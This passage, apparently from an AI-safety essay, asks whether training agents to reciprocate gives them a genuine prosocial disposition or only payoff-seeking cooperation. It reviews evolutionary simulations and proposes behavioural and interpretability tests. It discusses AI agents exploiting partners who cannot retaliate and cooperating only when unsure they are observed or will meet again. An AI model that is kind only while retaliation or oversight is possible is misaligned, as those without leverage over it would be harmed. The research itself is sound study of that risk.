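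Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's social instincts for their relevance to AI safety, likewise opposed relying on an evolution-like search in which AIs benefit from cooperating. He hopes instead to learn how people's innate social drives work and adapt them for AI. Another commenter preferred the word "contingent" to "unnatural", since kindness often appears in nature.

These replies give good reason to think that developers could create a prosocial disposition on purpose, but little reason to expect one from training that rewards an agent only for its own payoff. They therefore weaken the skeptical argument about such agents only slightly.

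Paul Christiano is more optimistic. According to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, he finds it plausible that AI will be at least somewhat nice, in the way that people are somewhat nice to animals. Most animals can neither repay people nor punish them, so if human kindness grew out of reciprocity, it has spread beyond those who can reciprocate.

### How reciprocity could lead to generosity

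The argument for a general prosocial disposition is that learned behavior can persist where the reason training rewarded it no longer applies. The main example is evolution. Soares points out in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that people regularly give up some genetic success for other things they value. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, describe a similar puzzle in laboratory games. People often cooperate in anonymous, one-round prisoner's dilemmas, and they give money away in the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other must accept the division.

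Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, showed how selection for reciprocity alone could produce such generosity. Each of their simulations ran for 10,000 generations. In each generation, 500 agents paired up to play a prisoner's dilemma. Some games had one round, and others continued for a random number of rounds. Each agent saw a noisy clue about which kind of game it was in, then either played tit-for-tat or defected throughout. Agents with higher payoffs tended to have more offspring.

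In the first set of simulations, agents correctly worked out from the clue which kind of game was more likely, and only their response to that belief could evolve. At the start, they almost never cooperated when they believed a game was one-off. The table shows how often they cooperated under that belief by the end, in simulations where half of all games were one-off and the partner gained three times what the cooperator gave up.

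| Chance that a game believed to be one-off was really repeated | Average length of repeated games | Cooperation when agents believed the game was one-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16% | 5 rounds | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 47% |

Cooperation evolved because the two possible mistakes differ in cost. An agent that cooperates in a one-off game loses the cost of one favor, whereas an agent that defects at the start of a repeated game can lose a whole series of exchanges. Let c be the cost of cooperating, b the benefit to the partner, L the average length of a repeated game, and q the chance that an apparently one-off game is really repeated. If the partner always plays tit-for-tat in repeated games, cooperating is better when

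q(b − c)(L − 1) > c

In the table's first row, cooperating is worthwhile because the left side, 0.16 × 2 × 4 = 1.28, exceeds the cost of 1. In the worked example, cooperating costs 2, gives the partner 4, and repeated games average ten rounds, so cooperating is worthwhile if q, the probability of meeting the partner again, is above one ninth. A selfish agent in that example should therefore cooperate even when it is 85% sure that it will never meet its partner again.

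In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but how much evidence they needed to believe a game was repeated could evolve. They evolved to need very little. With the same modest benefits, they cooperated in about 60% of one-off games and defected in only 1% of repeated ones. The main results also held when agents defected by accident 5% of the time and responded to any defection by never cooperating again.

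This weakens the fourth step of the skeptical argument. A policy can earn the most reward on average and still help partners who cannot repay, because the agent can't reliably identify them. But this generosity requires no concern for the partner. If repeated games average ten rounds, a rational selfish agent with the same clues about which games are one-off would cooperate in about two thirds of the one-off games. It would stop cooperating in those games if the clues became certain. Delton and colleagues found that better clues reduced cooperation only slightly, but even the best clues they tested left agents wrong about 7% of the time.

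The model also had no unconditional cooperators, and its agents played tit-for-tat whenever they cooperated. It can therefore explain why an agent would risk cooperating once with a stranger, but not why the agent would keep cooperating with a partner that had repeatedly shown it would not retaliate.

### Objections to the evolutionary model

McNally and Tanner objected that the simulated strategies were too rigid. An agent that defected in the first round could never switch to cooperating, and tit-for-tat players could not forgive it. If players can recover from a bad start, a first defection does less damage and there is less reason to be generous. In their *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011), Delton and colleagues accepted that this might weaken selection for generosity but argued that selection would still favor it.

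Raihani and Bshary report, however, that when Zefferman added repentant and forgiving strategies in 2014, the advantage of cooperating in apparently one-off games shrank greatly and sometimes reversed. Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*, answered that in those cases, defecting first was the best choice even in a game certain to be long. An agent then loses nothing by mistaking a repeated game for a one-off, so their model predicts no generosity either. This is a fair defense of the model, but it narrows the conclusion, since reciprocity then leads to generosity only if defecting first in a repeated game leaves an agent worse off.

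Delton and Krasnow also acknowledged that they had assumed reciprocity without explaining its origin. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, question that assumption. In their simulated game, players took turns transferring any part of an endowment, and each transfer doubled in value. When strategies could vary in only two ways, repeated play led to lasting cooperation. With slightly more flexible strategies, cooperation often arose but always collapsed. It collapsed because some players gave more than they received from stingy partners but less than they received from generous ones. These players invaded cooperative populations and then lost out to players who steadily reduced their transfers.

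Competition between groups did not reliably sustain cooperation either, but repeated play and group competition together often did. Agents then became generous toward members of their own group and ungenerous toward outsiders. Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern when people from two groups in Papua New Guinea played a one-off version of the game. The odds of a larger first transfer were about six times as high when the partner came from the player's own group. If this account is right, people's evolved generosity was selective from the start, and reciprocity only partly caused it.

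People also adjust their generosity to the situation. Raihani and Bshary cite evidence that people cooperate less when a relationship is about to end or when nobody is watching. They suggest several other reasons for helping strangers, such as finding good long-term partners. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (2021) considers whether people carry over cooperative habits from repeated interactions or are willing to repay kindness at a cost to themselves. It favors the second explanation and finds the habits weak.

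Human evolution is good evidence that selection for reproductive success can produce creatures that help others without expecting anything back. It is much weaker evidence that rewarding reciprocity would be enough to do so, because people's generosity may have had other causes.

### Do the same conditions hold in training?

Delton and colleagues' result depends on agents being unsure whether they will meet again. Training sometimes creates this uncertainty. About one in ten of Baker's training games lasted a single round, and the agents got no clue about which ones. So they had a selfish reason to cooperate at first, but they could not learn what to do when a meeting was probably one-off.

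Weis and colleagues used only repeated games, but their agents' cooperation also depended on uncertainty, in this case about what kind of partner each agent had.

Reciprocators must also be common. If partners cooperate in a fraction a of repeated games, the left side of the inequality becomes a × q(b − c)(L − 1), which falls to zero among independent learners that have all learned to defect. A bad start must be hard to repair too, as it is with Melting Pot's grim reciprocators, but much less so with a forgiving partner like approximate Markov tit-for-tat.

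Human evolution had other features that training often lacks. A commenter on *The curious case of pretty good human inner/outer alignment* points out that genes spread locally, so our ancestors often dealt with others who had inherited similar strategies. This made some cooperation worthwhile, but the commenter doubts that a powerful AI would have reason to see its actions as linked to ours. Self-play pairs an agent with others very like itself, but that similarity disappears when the agent meets a stranger. Most of these training methods also lack the competition between groups in Efferson and colleagues' model.

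Delton and colleagues' agents became generous because they could not be sure a meeting was one-off, so more capable agents, which may be better at telling, could become less generous. Suppose an agent in the worked example believes a meeting is one-off, but has a 16% chance of being wrong. Cooperating is then the better choice. If the agent learns to read the clues better and its chance of being wrong falls to 5%, defecting becomes the better choice, even though its reward has not changed. A prosocial disposition would not depend on the agent's uncertainty in this way.

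### Tests that would separate the explanations

An agent that cooperates only to increase its own reward should behave differently from one with a prosocial disposition when kindness brings no return. The table lists the predictions for an agent that understands its situation, along with the closest published evidence.

| Situation | A strategy that pays | A prosocial disposition | Closest evidence |
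| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An unconditional cooperator | Exploit it | Keep cooperating | Weis and colleagues' agents mostly defected against partners they had identified as non-reciprocators |
| A known last round | Defect | Cooperate with a cooperative partner | Learners facing tit-for-tat cooperate until the last round, then defect |
| A meeting known to be one-off | Defect | Cooperate with a partner expected to cooperate | Baker's agents met a program for the first time in the last round but did not know it was the last |
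| A partner unable to retaliate | Take whatever is profitable | Hold back from harming it | In *Pedagogical Games*, training on two-player reciprocity did not reduce a language model's harmful actions elsewhere |
| A rising cost of helping | Stop when the expected return no longer covers the cost | Stop at a cost that depends on how much the partner benefits | No clear test with trained reciprocators |

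Researchers have most often tested trained agents with partners that always cooperate. Cooperating with these partners doesn't show whether an agent is prosocial, because plain tit-for-tat would cooperate with them too. Letting the agent keep learning from its own reward would not settle the question either, since the new training could teach even a prosocial agent to exploit its partner. Researchers should therefore test the policy before any further training.

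The last-round test requires an agent that can detect when the game is ending. Weis and colleagues considered 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave roughly as they would in an endless game. Such a network may cooperate in round 100 only because it failed to track the round number. A visible signal marking the last round would help, but an agent trained with it in a social dilemma would learn directly that defecting in that round is profitable. Researchers could instead teach the agent what the signal means in a game with no conflict of interest, then introduce the signal in a prisoner's dilemma.

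This is easier to test in language models because a prompt can state that a round is the last. Anthropic's leading models mostly cooperated in such a round, as expected if they have a prosocial disposition, but this does not show that learning reciprocity caused the cooperation.

For one-off meetings, a better experiment would vary the stated chance of meeting again. In the worked example, a selfish agent that expects its partner to play tit-for-tat in any repeated game should switch from defecting to cooperating once that chance reaches about one ninth. An agent with a strong enough prosocial disposition should cooperate even when the chance is zero. Delton and colleagues' explanation predicts the same switch as pure selfishness if the agent believes the stated chance. An agent that has learned to distrust such statements might also cooperate at zero, so researchers would need to check whether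 the agent believes them.

An unconditional cooperator never retaliates, but it could, so an agent might treat it well as a precaution. Testing the agent with a bystander that cannot act removes this reason, much as the dictator game does for people by giving the recipient no way to respond. *Pedagogical Games* comes closest to this test, but it measured harmful actions in general, not whether the model would give up reward to spare a particular bystander.

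Varying how much payoff an agent gives up to help would show whether its helping depends on expected reciprocation or on the value it places on its partner's payoff. Suppose helping always gives the partner 4. With a tit-for-tat partner and a 0.9 chance of another round, a selfish agent should help if it gives up less than 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. This limit drops to 2 at a 0.5 chance and to zero in a known last round. An agent that gives weight w to its partner's payoff and 1 − w to its own should still help in the last round if it gives up less than 4w/(1 − w), which is about 2.7 when w is 0.4.

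Tests should also vary how much the partner benefits from cooperation. Tit-for-tat ignores payoffs, so an agent that has merely learned it as a habit will cooperate whenever its partner has just cooperated. It will do so even in the last round, however much reward it gives up, and even when cooperating does not help the partner. An agent with a prosocial disposition should stop giving up reward when nobody benefits. In the Coin Game, for example, it should leave the other player's coins alone when taking them causes harm, but collect them if it can see that taking them has become harmless. Varying the benefit can therefore distinguish concern for the partner from habit, which the other tests may confuse.

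### What a network's internal workings could add

Researchers could also look for the cause of cooperation inside the network. Baker relied only on behavior to infer that agents tracked reputations. A more direct test would look for a pattern of internal activity that represents whether a partner is likely to retaliate, then alter that pattern during play. If the agent starts exploiting its partner when the network wrongly represents retaliation as impossible, its earlier restraint probably depended on expecting retaliation.

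Some agents already separate habit from expected reward. Weis and colleagues' predictive agents choose each action with a probability proportional to

p(a) × exp(βQ(a))

Here p(a) is the network's prediction, based on past play, of how likely the agent is to take action a. Q(a) is the future reward the agent estimates by simulating the game, and β controls how strongly that estimate affects the choice. A researcher could compare p and Q when cooperating brings no return. If Q is higher for defecting but the agent cooperates because p is much higher for cooperating, the agent is following a habit that its reward estimate does not support.

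Weis and colleagues used this formula to train and run their agents, not to investigate the agents' motives, and no published studies seem to examine trained reciprocators in this way. Even if researchers found such a habit, it might not involve any concern for the partner. To test for concern, they would also need to alter the network's representation of how much the partner benefits, if it has one, and see whether the agent stops helping.
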